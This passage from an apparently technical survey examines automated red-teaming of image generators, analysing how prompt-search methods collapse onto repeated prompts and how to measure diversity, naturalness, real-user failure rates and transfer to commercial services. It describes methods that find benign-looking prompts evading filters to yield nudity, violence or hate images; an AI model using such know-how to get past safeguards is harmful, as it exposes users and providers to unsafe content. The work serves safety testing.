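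The feedback itself causes the narrowing. Suppose the prompt writer starts with two kinds of prompt, rainy streets and café terraces, and chooses each half the time. Streets succeed in 60% of attempts and terraces in 50%. If each update multiplies the weight of a kind of prompt by exp(0.5 × its success rate), then after 50 updates the streets are ahead by a factor of

exp(0.5 × 50 × (0.60 − 0.50)) = exp(2.5) ≈ 12

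Terrace prompts now make up only 8% of the total, although they work almost as well as street prompts. The reward depends only on how well a prompt works, so the thousandth rainy-street prompt gets as much reward as the first.

An in-context search can narrow even though its model never changes. FLIRT's scoring rule keeps the four highest-scoring examples and does not exclude copies. If the best example scores 1.8 and the writer repeats it word for word, the copy will also score about 1.8 and replace a weaker example. Once the list holds three or four near-identical prompts, the writer will very probably produce another.

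### Counting distinct finds

Mehrabi and colleagues report the share of unique prompts next to each success rate, so readers can estimate how many different prompts succeeded. On the medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, 90.8% of the scoring rule's prompts succeeded, but only 30.8% of all its prompts were unique. A run of 1,000 prompts therefore contained about 308 different prompts, and no more than that many different prompts can have succeeded.

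Scoring combined with "last in, first out," which lets only one example change, succeeded on 56.3% of prompts, and 95.1% of its prompts were unique. In a run of 1,000 prompts, 49 would therefore repeat an earlier one. Even if all 49 were successes, at least 563 − 49 = 514 different prompts succeeded, which is at least 1.7 times as many as the method with the much higher success rate found.

The same arithmetic gives a range for each target. The baseline is again the method from Perez and colleagues.

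| Target | Unique prompts, scoring | Unique prompts, scoring with last in, first out | Distinct finds per 1,000 prompts, scoring | Distinct finds, scoring with last in, first out | Distinct finds, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 57.1% | 97.3% | 423–571 | 670–697 | 314–336 |
| Safe, weak | 71.6% | 97.1% | 510–716 | 653–682 | 317–344 |
| Safe, medium | 30.8% | 95.1% | 216–308 | 514–563 | 226–239 |
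| Safe, strong | 38.1% | 91.9% | 227–381 | 337–418 | 177–186 |
| Safe, maximum | 88.8% | 96.8% | 298–410 | 314–346 | 121–141 |

On the medium setting, scoring has almost four times the baseline's success rate, but it may not have found any more distinct prompts.

These ranges assume that "unique" means distinct strings. If Mehrabi and colleagues counted only prompts that appear exactly once, scoring could have produced up to 654 different prompts on the medium setting, and its lower rank there would no longer be certain. Two strings can also differ by only a comma, so the ranges overstate the real variety.

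The choice of prompt writer affects collapse as much as the update rule does. On the weak setting with one set of seed prompts, the scoring rule succeeded 86.6% of the time with BLOOM as the writer and 95.4% with Falcon, but only 3.9% of BLOOM's prompts were unique, compared with 90.5% of Falcon's. BLOOM found at most 39 different successful prompts, and Falcon found at least 859. On the maximum setting, only 34.0% of Falcon's prompts were unique.

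Mehrabi and colleagues then added the diversity objective to the score, keeping the weight on effectiveness at 1 and raising the weight on diversity. As the diversity weight rose, the share of unique prompts went up and the success rate went down, so a tester can set the weight to choose a tradeoff between them. But the diversity objective compares the four current examples only with one another, not with the hundreds of prompts the search has already tried, so the writer can still return to those earlier prompts.

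### Rewarding prompts that differ from earlier ones

Curiosity-driven red teaming keeps that record. Hong and colleagues add three terms to the usual reinforcement learning objective, the judge's score R minus the KL penalty:

average of [ R(y) − β × KL(π, π_ref) − λ_E × log π(x | z) + λ_1 × B_words(x) + λ_2 × B_meaning(x) ]

The term with λ_E is an entropy bonus. The logarithm of a probability is close to zero for a prompt the writer produces almost every time and strongly negative for a rare one, so subtracting it rewards a writer that spreads its choices. It also loosens the tie to the original model. Without the novelty terms, the optimal writer gives each prompt a probability proportional to

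π_ref(x | z)^(β / (β + λ_E)) × exp(R / (β + λ_E))

With the study's weights, β = 0.001 and λ_E = 0.01, the exponent on π_ref is 1/11. If the original model is 1,000 times as likely to generate one prompt as another, this exponent reduces the ratio to 1.9, so prompts that the original model would hardly ever generate now have a realistic chance of appearing.

Randomness alone doesn't produce new finds, because a writer that chooses evenly among 20 old prompts is quite random and never writes anything new. The two novelty rewards deal with this by comparing each prompt with every prompt the writer has produced during training:

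B_words(x) = −Σ over n of SelfBLEU(x, n)

B_meaning(x) = −Σ over earlier prompts x′ of cos(φ(x), φ(x′))

SelfBLEU measures how many of a prompt's n-word sequences also occur in earlier prompts. If the writer has already produced "commuters crossing a street in steady drizzle," then four of the six two-word sequences in "commuters crossing a bridge in steady drizzle" are repeats, and the reward falls. The second reward compares prompts by meaning, using the vectors φ(x) from a sentence embedding model. It falls even for a prompt such as "people hurrying home in a downpour," which describes nearly the same thing in almost entirely different words.

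In the movie-review test, the entropy bonus alone slightly increased variety in meaning but not in wording. The word-overlap reward increased both, and all three terms together gave the most variety without lowering the success rate. Sampling the writer's words more randomly also helped, but much less.

When successes are rare, the novelty rewards can also raise the success rate, as they did against two chatbots, probably because they push the writer away from prompts that don't work. Each method generated 120,000 prompts against the chatbot Vicuna. The curiosity-driven writer found around 50,000 different prompts that drew replies with a toxicity score above 0.9, and the other methods found around 500. One of those methods rewarded variety in the chatbot's replies and compared them only within the current batch. It drew toxic replies more often than the curiosity-driven writer, but mostly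 by repeating identical prompts, so a reward for variety needs to compare against earlier batches too.

The results of plain reinforcement learning also varied enormously between runs. Against GPT-3.5, four runs that differed only in their random seeds found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395 different prompts above the same threshold, so a single run isn't enough to establish how many failures a method finds.

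Hong and colleagues also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1. The prompt-writing model received harmless example prompts from a public collection and produced 10,000 prompts with each training method. Curiosity-driven training produced prompts that varied much more in wording and meaning than those from plain reinforcement learning, at a similar success rate.

The judge makes this result harder to interpret. Hong and colleagues counted successes with a ready-made detector from Falconsai. When Kharlapenko and colleagues rescored the method's output, all the successes counted by this kind of detector disappeared. A writer that earns extra reward for novelty will explore widely, and it can find many different false alarms if the judge is weak. The chatbot results show signs of the same problem. In one published example of a toxic reply, Llama 2 explains that cats can't be friends with humans, which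 the classifier rated 99% likely to be toxic.

### What GenBreak's diversity scores measure

Wang and colleagues compare each GenBreak prompt with only the latest 1,000 prompts, so the penalty for resembling an old prompt fades as that prompt drops out of the pool. This lets the model that writes the prompts keep its successful approaches after training. If each prompt were compared with every earlier one, the reward for any kind of prompt that works would keep falling, and the model might eventually stop producing it.

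The drawback is that a search can cycle from streets to terraces to beaches and back, earning a novelty reward each time. The permanent record may be better for a tester who saves every prompt from training, because the writer then doesn't need to retain old approaches.

For its reward for varied pictures, GenBreak uses DreamSim, a model trained to match human judgments of visual similarity. With ψ(y) as DreamSim's list of numbers for a picture, the reward is

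−average over recent pictures y′ of cos(ψ(y), ψ(y′))

Wang and colleagues score how varied the results are in wording, meaning and images. Each score is 1 minus the average overlap or similarity, so higher scores mean more variety. The scores are for nudity on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with its filters.

| Method | Success rate | Wording | Meaning | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.7% | 0.073 | 0.095 | 0.338 |
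| Curiosity-driven red teaming | 2.9% | 0.863 | 0.474 | 0.418 |
| *ART* | 0.0% | 0.727 | 0.745 | 0.739 |
| GenBreak | 60.8% | 0.713 | 0.352 | 0.370 |

Plain reinforcement learning collapsed almost completely, but novelty rewards prevented this in the other two trained prompt-writing models. GenBreak's prompts are less varied than those of curiosity-driven red teaming, which Wang and colleagues attribute to GenBreak's stricter goals. Fewer prompts can avoid listed words, pass the filters and still produce a harmful picture.

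The scores cover all prompts, though, including those that failed. *ART* has the most varied pictures in the table because nearly all of them are harmless. The 0.863 for curiosity-driven red teaming likewise comes from a set in which 97% of the prompts failed. For hate, plain reinforcement learning wrote nearly the same prompt every time, scoring 0.008 for variety in wording, yet its pictures scored 0.658 for variety, far above GenBreak's 0.419. Most of the pictures from plain reinforcement learning were harmless too, with an average harm score of 0.145. The paper also plots variety among pictures above each level of harm, but those sets still include pictures that the filters blocked. A useful score would cover only harmful pictures that got past the filters.

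Wang and colleagues' scoring method can also hide repetition. Like Hong and colleagues, who used 100 prompts per subset, they average results over subsets of prompts because larger sets naturally overlap more. If a writer can produce only 1,000 prompts, all equally likely, a sample of 100 would contain about 95 different prompts and look varied, although a run of 10,000 would contain each prompt about ten times.

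### New words for the same picture

A search can be narrow even when an accurate wording score is high. GenBreak's wording score of 0.713 suggests a broad set of prompts. But GenBreak prints randomly chosen examples of its successes on commercial services, and all eight nudity prompts shown for Leonardo.ai and fal.ai use the same theme. If the choice was random, that theme probably accounts for at least 69% of the nudity successes on those services, since a smaller share would produce eight out of eight less than 5% of the time. A developer who fixed that one theme might therefore remove most of these successes, which can't be seen from the wording score.

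Scores for meaning and images catch more of this, but an average distance doesn't show how many kinds of failure the search found. Suppose half the failures show nearly identical rainy streets, half show nearly identical beaches, and the distance between a street and a beach is 0.8. About half of all pairs are 0.8 apart and the rest are close to zero, so the average is about 0.4. A set with 50 different kinds of scene, each 0.4 away from the others, gets almost the same score.

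Any of these scores can also be high when the search has covered only one kind of harm. GenBreak avoids this by training a separate writer for each kind. FLIRT's seeds covered seven kinds of harm, but it reports one success rate for all of them, so a run could use most of its 1,000 rounds on nudity and still score high on variety.

### Staying close to the seeds

A search may look varied only because people gave it varied seeds. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested this with RPG-RT, which trains a prompt-writing model on ranked rewrites of the starting prompts. They gave it 33 human-written seeds, used their calibrated judge as the reward, and allowed about 150 target calls per seed. To measure how tightly the prompts from each seed clustered, they computed the cosine similarity of the prompts' embeddings, which averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.51 to 0.98.

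For RISE, the same team's method for evolving written strategies, the average was 0.54 with three starting scenes. RISE also produced 18 to 23 different two-word sequences per attempt, compared with about 6 for RPG-RT. This fits with RPG-RT's failure on simpler seeds, which the team tried in more and less explicit versions.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to RPG-RT. Its reward includes a term for keeping the new picture similar to one made from the original prompt, so the method is supposed to stay near its seeds. RISE mostly starts from one-sentence scenes, which leave far more room to vary the wording. The seed swap is stronger evidence than the similarity figures, because a method that could explore on its own should have found at least a few violations from other starting points. But DALL-E 3 rarely fails, so zero successes could also mean that the search was too short.

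### Searching a grid of failures

In quality-diversity search, the tester lists the kinds of failure in advance, and the program looks for the best example of each. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* that word overlap and embedding distance miss important differences between prompts, because two prompts can be far apart on both measures and still be the same attack on the same weakness. Their grid for chatbots has 154 cells, one for each combination of 14 categories of harm and 11 styles of attack. Each cell keeps the prompt that drew the most harmful reply for that combination.

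Two numbers summarize the grid. Coverage is the share of cells that contain a prompt, and the QD-score is the sum of all the cells' harm scores. A small grid for the umbrella search might look like this, with the best score in each cell.

| Scene | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Street | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Terrace | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Beach | empty | 0.8 |

Coverage is five cells out of six, or 83%, and the QD-score is 2.9. A search that found a thousand rainy streets and nothing else would have a coverage of 17% and a QD-score of at most 1. Coverage alone overstates the result because it counts the sunny street that scored 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, only three of the six cells contain a find.

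To fill the grid, the method trains four prompt writers, each with some of the attack styles. The program assigns a writer a particular cell, and the reward is the product of the harm score, the probability that the reply belongs to the requested category, and the probability that the prompt has the requested style. A rainy street with a harm score of 0.9 gets almost no reward if the assigned cell called for a sunny terrace. Each cell also has its own store of past prompts for training, so an easy cell can't crowd out the others.

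Across chatbots from GPT-2 to GPT-5, the method improved on earlier ones by about 26% in QD-score and 28% in coverage. The comparison somewhat favors it, because the earlier methods didn't train on the grid used for scoring. The grid also depends on another model to label each prompt's style, and a wrong label puts a prompt in the wrong cell. In the first set of experiments, the labeler was a language model with only three billion parameters.

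Most work of this kind has been on language models. Rainbow Teaming, an earlier method, evolves prompts in a similar grid without training a model to write them. For an image generator, the attack styles would have to be replaced by visible features, such as the kind of scene, the people shown, or whether the image looks like a photograph or a painting. A judge could label these from the image.

A larger grid requires more pictures. If each of 154 cells fails once in 100 attempts, a tester needs about 300 pictures per cell to have a 95% chance of finding a given cell's failure, or roughly 46,000 in all. Generating them one at a time, at six seconds each, takes a little over three days. The grid also can't reveal a kind of failure that nobody thought to list, so some of the testing should be done without a grid.

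### Starting from more varied prompts

Because a search depends so much on its seeds, a tester can also start from more varied ones. *From Seed to Harvest* (Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) did this with harmless-sounding prompts from Adversarial Nibbler, Google's public competition. These human-written prompts were also repetitive, with only 3,748 different prompts among the 6,105, and there were eight times as many in the sexual category as in the hate category. The team chose 250 prompts each for bias, hate, sexual content and violence, from as many participants as possible.

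Their method, Seed2Harvest, expands each of these 1,000 seeds in a fixed sequence. The team read the participants' explanations and identified seven ways in which people varied prompts, such as changing the place or the people described. Four commercial and open language models each wrote five versions of a seed in each of the seven ways. The k-means clustering algorithm sorted each group of 20 versions into four clusters by meaning, and the program kept one version from each cluster, giving 28 new prompts per seed. The language models refused some requests, so the final set had 27,650 prompts. The expansion took about 12 hours of computing. Five image generators then drew one picture for each prompt.

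To measure variety, the team counted the names of places and of national, religious and political groups in the prompts. They also calculated the Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

where p is the share of all mentions that go to one name. Entropy rises with the number of names and with how evenly the prompts use them. The table compares the expanded set with the original seeds and with two simpler sets of about 1,000 prompts each. The middle columns give the share of pictures that each detector flagged.

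| Prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion's filter | Q16 | Different names | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human seeds | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% | 58 | 5.28 |
| Models given only a seed | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% | 186 | 6.34 |
| Models given only a way of varying prompts | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% | 130 | 5.99 |
| Seed2Harvest | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% | 535 | 7.48 |

The increase from 58 names to 535 is partly due to size, because the expanded set has about 28 times as many prompts as the seeds. Entropy allows a fairer comparison. An entropy of H is equivalent to 2^H equally common names, which is about 39 for the seeds and 179 for the expanded set. By this measure, variety still grew four or five times, a large gain. A random sample of 1,000 expanded prompts would allow a fair comparison with the other sets, but the paper doesn't report one. Measuring the variety of names also suits the method,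 since two of the seven instructions given to the models were to change the places or the people.

Quaye and colleagues describe the success rates as comparable to those of the human seeds. That is generous, because two of the three detectors flagged a smaller share of pictures from the new prompts, one by a quarter and the other by more than a third. A bigger concern is that the detectors may be unreliable. NudeNet, which detects only nudity, flagged 31.1% of the pictures made from bias prompts and 35.6% of those made from sexual prompts, and Stable Diffusion's filter flagged slightly more of the bias pictures than of the sexual ones. Bias prompts may produce a surprising amount of nudity, but more likely many of the flags are false alarms, in which case the rates are weak evidence of which harms the new prompts find.

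A later version, *Bridging the Scale Gap* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2026), also applies the method to the I2P and CoPro collections and reports about 20 times more geographic and demographic coverage on average. The same question about size applies to that figure.

Seed2Harvest has no feedback loop, since the pictures don't influence later prompts. Its best use in a search is as a source of seeds. A tester could start each of 20 short searches from a different cluster of expanded prompts, which would make them less likely to all converge on the same failures. But Quaye and colleagues warn that expansion can also amplify the gaps and stereotypes in the original seeds.

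### Measuring how much a search covered

The check for collapse should start after a person or a calibrated judge has removed false alarms from the finds. The tester then removes duplicates, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. The number of distinct finds per 1,000 target calls is more informative than the success rate and takes no extra work to calculate.

Next, the tester groups the remaining prompts by meaning and, separately, the pictures by appearance. Software can do this with embeddings, but it needs a cutoff for how similar two items must be to share a group. The tester can set the cutoff by looking at about 50 pairs near a proposed value. If the prompts form 30 groups and the pictures only three, the search has found new words for the same few kinds of picture.

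The effective number of groups is 2 raised to the entropy in bits. Suppose an umbrella search has 400 distinct finds, with 340 rainy streets, 30 terraces, 20 beaches and 10 garden parties. The entropy is 0.83, and 2^0.83 is about 1.8, so this search found the equivalent of fewer than two equally common kinds of failure. A count of four kinds would not show how uneven the groups are.

The tester should also tabulate the failures found by category of harm, and by scene if possible, with the number of attempts next to each count. Finding no failures in a category is informative only if the search tried that category often. Loops tend to abandon difficult categories early, so attempts are often spread very unevenly. Running each category separately, with its own budget, avoids this.

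Finally, the tester repeats the search with different seed prompts and different random seeds, and compares the groups of failures. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals twice and checking how many they have caught before. If one run finds 12 kinds of failure, another finds 10, and 8 appear in both, the estimated total is

12 × 10 / 8 = 15

The two runs together found 14 kinds, so few may be left. If only 2 kinds appear in both, the estimate is 60, of which the runs have found only 20. This estimate is usually too low because both runs tend to find the easier failures. It also covers only failures that this kind of search can reach, so at least one of the repeat runs should use a different prompt writer. The results for BLOOM and Falcon suggest that changing the writer can matter more than changing the seeds.

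## Checking whether the prompts are natural

A varied list of prompts confirmed to produce unsafe images may still include some that nobody would type, and this affects how a developer should respond. A prompt that people already write is probably giving some of them unsafe images now, while one that only an automated search would produce mainly shows what a determined user could achieve. Papers describe both kinds as natural, benign or implicit, and these words can mean that a prompt reads as fluent language, contains no explicit words, looks harmless to a text classifier, or resembles what a real user would type.

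Suppose we run the umbrella search against a word list that includes "umbrella" and a text classifier that takes the whole sentence as input. A prompt can then pass any one of the four tests while failing the other three.

| Prompt | Fluent | No listed words | Harmless to the classifier | Like a real user's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "an umbrella pine on a dry hillside" | yes | no | yes | yes |
| "rainy street, 8k, highly detailed, digital art" | no | yes | yes | yes |
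| A 90-word paragraph about drizzle and the commuters' moods | yes | yes | yes | no |
| A string of unrelated word fragments | no | yes | yes | no |

### Fluent language

Perplexity is the usual measure of fluency. A language model reads the prompt and gives each token a probability p based on the tokens before it. For a prompt of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p )

If every token has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. AutoPrompt's average of 167 therefore means its prompts were about as hard to predict as a choice among 167 equally likely tokens at each step.

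Perplexity is an average over a prompt's tokens, so it can be low even if the prompt contains a short stretch of nonsense. For example, a prompt with 60 ordinary tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 20, followed by five nonsense tokens at 1 in 50,000, has a perplexity of only about 36, although the nonsense alone has a perplexity of 50,000. Chin and colleagues avoid most of this problem by measuring perplexity over short stretches of text.

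Training methods encourage fluent prompts through the KL penalty in the reward. GenBreak's reward also includes a classifier's estimate of the probability that a prompt is gibberish.

These measures compare a prompt with ordinary prose, but people often don't write image prompts in prose. *DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) contains 1.8 million different prompts from the public chat server where people tried out Stable Diffusion. The most common length was about 6 to 12 tokens. There was also a spike at 75 tokens, the model's limit, which means many users' prompts were cut off. Many prompts were lists of phrases separated by commas, with stock additions such as "highly detailed."

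Real users' prompts in I2P have higher perplexity than ICER's machine-written ones, so a strong fluency reward can make a model's prompts less like those of real users.

### Word lists and text classifiers

Word lists are easy to apply, but they can flag harmless prompts. For GenBreak, Wang and colleagues combined a public collection of explicit terms with their own additions, which include "chest" for nudity and "knife" and "sword" for violence. With this list, a treasure chest or a chef's knife counts as explicit. They report that one commercial service blocked a phrase about stars "visible to the naked eye." Word lists also miss violent scenes described in words that aren't on the list.

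Text classifiers assess the whole prompt, but they often disagree. *ART* tested four of them on prompts from Groot, an earlier method that rewrites unsafe prompts to make them look harmless. Of Groot's 33 prompts for hate, Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 30, while the other three classifiers flagged seven, three and none. Without Llama Guard, most of these prompts would have counted as safe. The four classifiers also flagged seven of 255 ordinary photo captions.

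*DiffusionDB* tested a text classifier on 2,000 real prompts labeled by hand. Only 36% of the prompts the classifier flagged were actually unsafe, and after a correction for how the sample was chosen, it caught about two-thirds of the unsafe ones. A search that keeps only prompts such a classifier passes loses many harmless prompts and keeps some openly unsafe ones.

The same method can therefore look natural in one study and not in another. In the *ART* team's test, 90.6% of the prompts from curiosity-driven red teaming passed all four text classifiers. Wang and colleagues found that nearly all of the method's prompts relied on sensitive keywords. Each team trained its own copy of the prompt-writing model, so the prompts were different, but a classifier and a word list would disagree about many prompts even if they checked the same set.

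### What harmless wording costs

FLIRT, the in-context method, offers the most direct test of the tradeoff between harmless wording and harmful pictures. Mehrabi and colleagues added a term to the score of the example list:

Score = Σ (NudeNet + Q16) + 0.5 × Σ (1 − toxicity)

Each sum runs over the four example prompts. The toxicity score comes from Perspective, a Google service built to detect abusive online comments. Suppose one prompt's picture scores 1.4 and its text has a toxicity of 0.9, while another prompt's picture scores 1.1 and its text has a toxicity of 0.1. The first prompt ranks higher without the new term, but adding the term brings the totals to 1.45 and 1.55, so the less toxic prompt ranks higher.

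The table shows the share of prompts that Perspective rated toxic and the share that succeeded, without and with this term. The last two columns, calculated from the others, give the possible range for the share of prompts that succeeded and were not rated toxic. A search for benign-looking prompts is meant to find these.

| Target | Toxic prompts | Success rate | Non-toxic successes, without the term | Non-toxic successes, with the term |
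|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 82.7% → 6.7% | 93.2% → 53.6% | 10.5–17.3% | 46.9–53.6% |
| Safe, weak | 43.6% → 0.0% | 84.7% → 98.2% | 41.1–56.4% | 98.2% |
| Safe, medium | 11.5% → 0.4% | 82.0% → 72.7% | 70.5–82.0% | 72.3–72.7% |
| Safe, strong | 1.2% → 0.5% | 86.8% → 70.0% | 85.6–86.8% | 69.5–70.0% |
| Safe, maximum | 18.8% → 1.8% | 36.2% → 21.6% | 17.4–36.2% | 19.8–21.6% |

On plain Stable Diffusion, the extra term lowered the success rate by 40 points, but the search found at least 2.7 times as many successes with non-toxic prompts, so it was much better for a tester who wants benign-looking prompts. On the strong setting, almost none of the prompts were toxic even without the extra term, and adding it only lowered the success rate.

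The rise on the weak setting, from 84.7% to 98.2%, is harder to interpret. FLIRT's scoring rule often leads the search to settle on a few prompts and repeat them, and the results of this test don't include the share of unique prompts. The search may have found one harmless-sounding prompt that nearly always works. Mehrabi and colleagues also used only one set of seed prompts here, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

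A low Perspective score is weak evidence that a prompt is benign. Perspective was designed to detect abusive comments, so it may well give a low score to a calm description of a bloody scene. *ART* judged all of FLIRT's prompts harmful and left the method out of its comparison. It doesn't mention testing FLIRT's low-toxicity version, which might have done better.

GenBreak's tests show the tradeoff across methods. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the share of prompts that passed the filters on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and produced a harmful image. The second figure excludes prompts with a listed word. The last column gives the average harm score of the images, from 0 to 1, including images the filters would have blocked.

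| Method | Nudity | Violence | Hate | Average harm score (nudity, violence, hate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity-driven red teaming | 2.9% / 0.0% | 0.2% / 0.0% | 2.9% / 0.0% | 0.76, 0.88, 0.58 |
| *ART* | 0.0% / 0.0% | 4.6% / 3.2% | 3.6% / 2.4% | 0.04, 0.08, 0.05 |
| GenBreak | 60.8% / 57.9% | 89.7% / 86.2% | 84.6% / 78.9% | 0.81, 0.88, 0.54 |

The curiosity-trained writer produced strongly harmful images, but its few successes against the filters all used listed words. *ART*'s prompts and nearly all of its pictures were mild. *ART* had reported a 57.9% success rate on the same generator, but under a looser rule that counted a success if any of five images received one flag. Many of its original successes may therefore have been borderline pictures.

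GenBreak's prompts passed two text classifiers and mostly avoided listed words while producing harmful images, so it seems to escape the tradeoff. However, its reward and its writer's instructions both targeted that combination. The result is evidence that the filters have gaps, but it doesn't show that an ordinary user would write such prompts.

### When people judge the prompts

People can judge a prompt in ways that classifiers can't, but they find it harder than judging an image. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish et al., 2024) describes Google's public competition to find harmless-looking prompts that produce unsafe images. Five professional raters checked each submission, and one item in ten had a known answer. The raters agreed with the known answers 92% of the time for images and 82% for prompts. If the errors are independent, a single rater judges both the prompt and the image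 correctly about 75% of the time.

Ma and colleagues had three people evaluate ADVPIE, a method that feeds a judge's scores and reasons back to a vision-language model. Each annotator judged both whether the prompt would look benign to a human moderator and whether the image was harmful. The table gives ADVPIE's success rate under three rules for annotator agreement, alongside the rate from Gemma, the automated judge.

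| Target | All three agree | At least two agree | At least one says yes | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, safety-trained | 1.5% | 11.5% | 34.0% | 30.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1, safety-trained | 2.5% | 15.0% | 33.5% | 32.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 3.0% | 12.0% | 36.5% | 57.8% |
| FLUX | 2.0% | 11.0% | 37.0% | 58.7% |

If each annotator gave one overall verdict per pair, the FLUX figures imply a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.16. That is barely better than chance and far below what Kharlapenko and colleagues' annotators reached when they judged pictures alone for nudity. Ma and colleagues' annotators had even discussed examples beforehand to agree on a shared standard.

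The study also doesn't report what share of the prompts looked benign. An 11% success rate could mean that nearly all the prompts looked benign and few images were harmful, or that few prompts looked benign and many images were harmful. Ma and colleagues conclude that the prompts are "genuinely benign in appearance," but the combined rate can't support that.

In one search that Ma and colleagues ran on a commercial service, the starting prompt was a harmless scene about a doctor's visit. All 20 rewrites describe blood, injury or graphic surgery in plain words, yet the paper calls them "superficially benign" because the service accepted them. For commercial services, Ma and colleagues treated acceptance as proof that a prompt was safe. But Wang and colleagues found that one provider had no filter for violence, and acceptance by such a service is not evidence that a prompt's wording is harmless.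 A paper should state which check its prompts passed, for example "passed OpenAI's moderation," and use "benign" only for prompts that people have judged harmless separately from the images.

A prompt that everyone considers harmless may still come from someone trying to get a forbidden picture. *DataPerf* (2022), which describes the Nibbler competition, distinguishes benign prompts, whose wording suggests no wish for an unsafe image, from subversive ones, which people write to get past filters. Quaye and colleagues later sorted the competition's seven kinds of wording similarly. They thought that five, including vague phrasing and mentions of particular places, could occur in ordinary use, and that two occur mostly in adversarial prompts. A tester can sort discovered prompts the same way and give priority to those that could occur in ordinary use.

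### How often an ordinary user would see a failure

None of these searches measures how often ordinary users get unsafe images. That rate depends on two things for each prompt:

rate = Σ over prompts of (share of requests that use the prompt) × (chance that the prompt fails)

A feedback loop estimates only the chance of failure, and only for prompts it selected because they fail often. It doesn't measure how many people type those prompts. GenBreak's 60.8% success rate, for example, doesn't depend on how often users write such prompts.

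Prompts that were not selected by a search give a better, though still rough, idea of how often generators produce harmful images. *InGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, tested five open generators with prompts that a vision-language model had written to describe real images from the internet. A second model checked one image per prompt and flagged 21.6% to 94.0% of the images from risky prompts, depending on the harm and the generator, but no more than 3.2% in any benign category.

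The true rate for ordinary requests could be far lower than 3.2%, because some flags are probably false alarms and the team wrote some benign prompts to be borderline. Some flags may be unrelated to violence or nudity, since the test covers copyrighted characters too. Descriptions of internet images also differ from what people ask a generator to draw.

A safety measure can also affect automated searches and ordinary users differently. *No Safe Dose* compared generators whose training data contained between 0% and 9.6% unsafe images. The share of unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 26.4% across that range, but only with adversarial prompts. A developer who judged cleaner training data by a feedback loop's success rate could see a clear improvement that ordinary users would not notice.

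To estimate how often ordinary users get unsafe images, a developer needs a log of real requests. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) used such logs to study a different failure, in which a generator reproduces parts of its training images. The researchers searched two collections of real prompts for phrases they had found to trigger this failure, and the search returned 3,883 different prompts from the image service Midjourney and 660 from DiffusionDB. They generated new images from 35 of the shortest prompts, and 15 of those prompts reproduced training images. That rate is not a reliable estimate for the longer prompts, but the method would also work for unsafe images.

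In the umbrella search, a tester could take all the confirmed finds and look for similar prompts in a random sample of a million real requests. Suppose 2,000 requests are close to a find. The tester generates images for 200 of them, and people confirm an unwanted umbrella in 30. The estimated rate is

(2,000 / 1,000,000) × (30 / 200) = 0.03%

At that rate, a service that makes 4 billion images a week would produce 1.2 million with unwanted umbrellas. The estimate is a minimum because it leaves out failures on requests unlike any of the prompts that red teaming found.

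Sampling the log directly would cover those too, but it would take much more checking, because false alarms would far outnumber such rare failures. The log also has to record how often each request occurs, since a failure on a prompt that 10,000 people type matters more than one on a prompt typed once.

The log has to come from the service under test, because people use different services in very different ways. DiffusionDB's prompts come from a server that banned sexual and violent images. On CivitAI, a site where people share image models and pictures, the share of images classed as unsafe for work rose from 56% in October 2023 to 73% in April 2024, according to earlier research cited in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025). Many of the people who posted those images presumably wanted them, so a useful log would also include some sign of what the user wanted, such as whether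 they reported the image or immediately reworded the request. Outside researchers rarely have such data, so the companies that run these services can best make this estimate.

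## Testing whether the prompts work on other systems

Outside researchers who lack a company's logs often can't afford to run a long search on its product. Many of them instead search a downloadable model and then send the prompts they find to commercial services. A prompt that succeeded on one system transfers if it also produces an unsafe image on another.

Searching for prompts on a downloadable model can save a lot of money. Training one GenBreak prompt writer appears to take about 64,000 images. At six seconds an image, a commercial service would take almost four and a half days to make them, and the tester would pay for every image. With a downloadable model, the tester needs only computing time. Someone who wants forbidden pictures can save the same money, and a provider that watches for suspicious accounts won't see most of the search because it happens elsewhere.

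Testing prompts on other systems also helps find the cause of a failure. If the same prompt produces unsafe images on several generators, the cause is probably something they share. Companies often train their generators on similar web data, and many image filters build on CLIP. Prompts that transfer widely can also be used to test new systems, although a system can pass such a test without being safe.

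### How to measure transfer

The usual measure is

transfer rate = prompts that succeed on both systems / prompts that succeeded on the first

This figure is misleading if the tester keeps every prompt that works once, because some work by luck. Suppose half the prompts in the umbrella search produce an umbrella in 80% of pictures and the other half in 20%. The tester draws one picture per prompt and keeps the prompts that worked. Four-fifths of the kept prompts come from the stronger half, so new pictures from the same generator would show an umbrella 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the time. If the second system scores 60%, the prompts have lost 8 percentage points, not the 40 implied by the transfer rate. The tester should therefore rerun the kept prompts on the first system and use that result as the baseline.

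The prompts also have to go to the second system unchanged. If a method rewrites them in response to the second system's images, it is running a new search, and the result no longer measures transfer. Both systems should get the same number of attempts per prompt. The same calibrated judge should score both sets of images, and its precision should be checked separately on each system.

As a control, the tester can also send the search's starting prompts to the second system without rewriting them. If 25% of them succeed, a transfer rate of 30% is weak evidence that the search helped.

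Some studies transfer the trained prompt writer instead of its prompts. It writes new prompts for the second system without further training, which tests whether its skill carries over.

### Versions of the same model

Mehrabi and colleagues ran FLIRT's scoring rule on plain Stable Diffusion and on Safe Latent Diffusion at each of its four strengths, then tested the successful prompts from each system on the other four. In the table, rows show the system where the search ran and columns show the system they tested the prompts on. A dash means the two are the same, since every prompt had already succeeded there.

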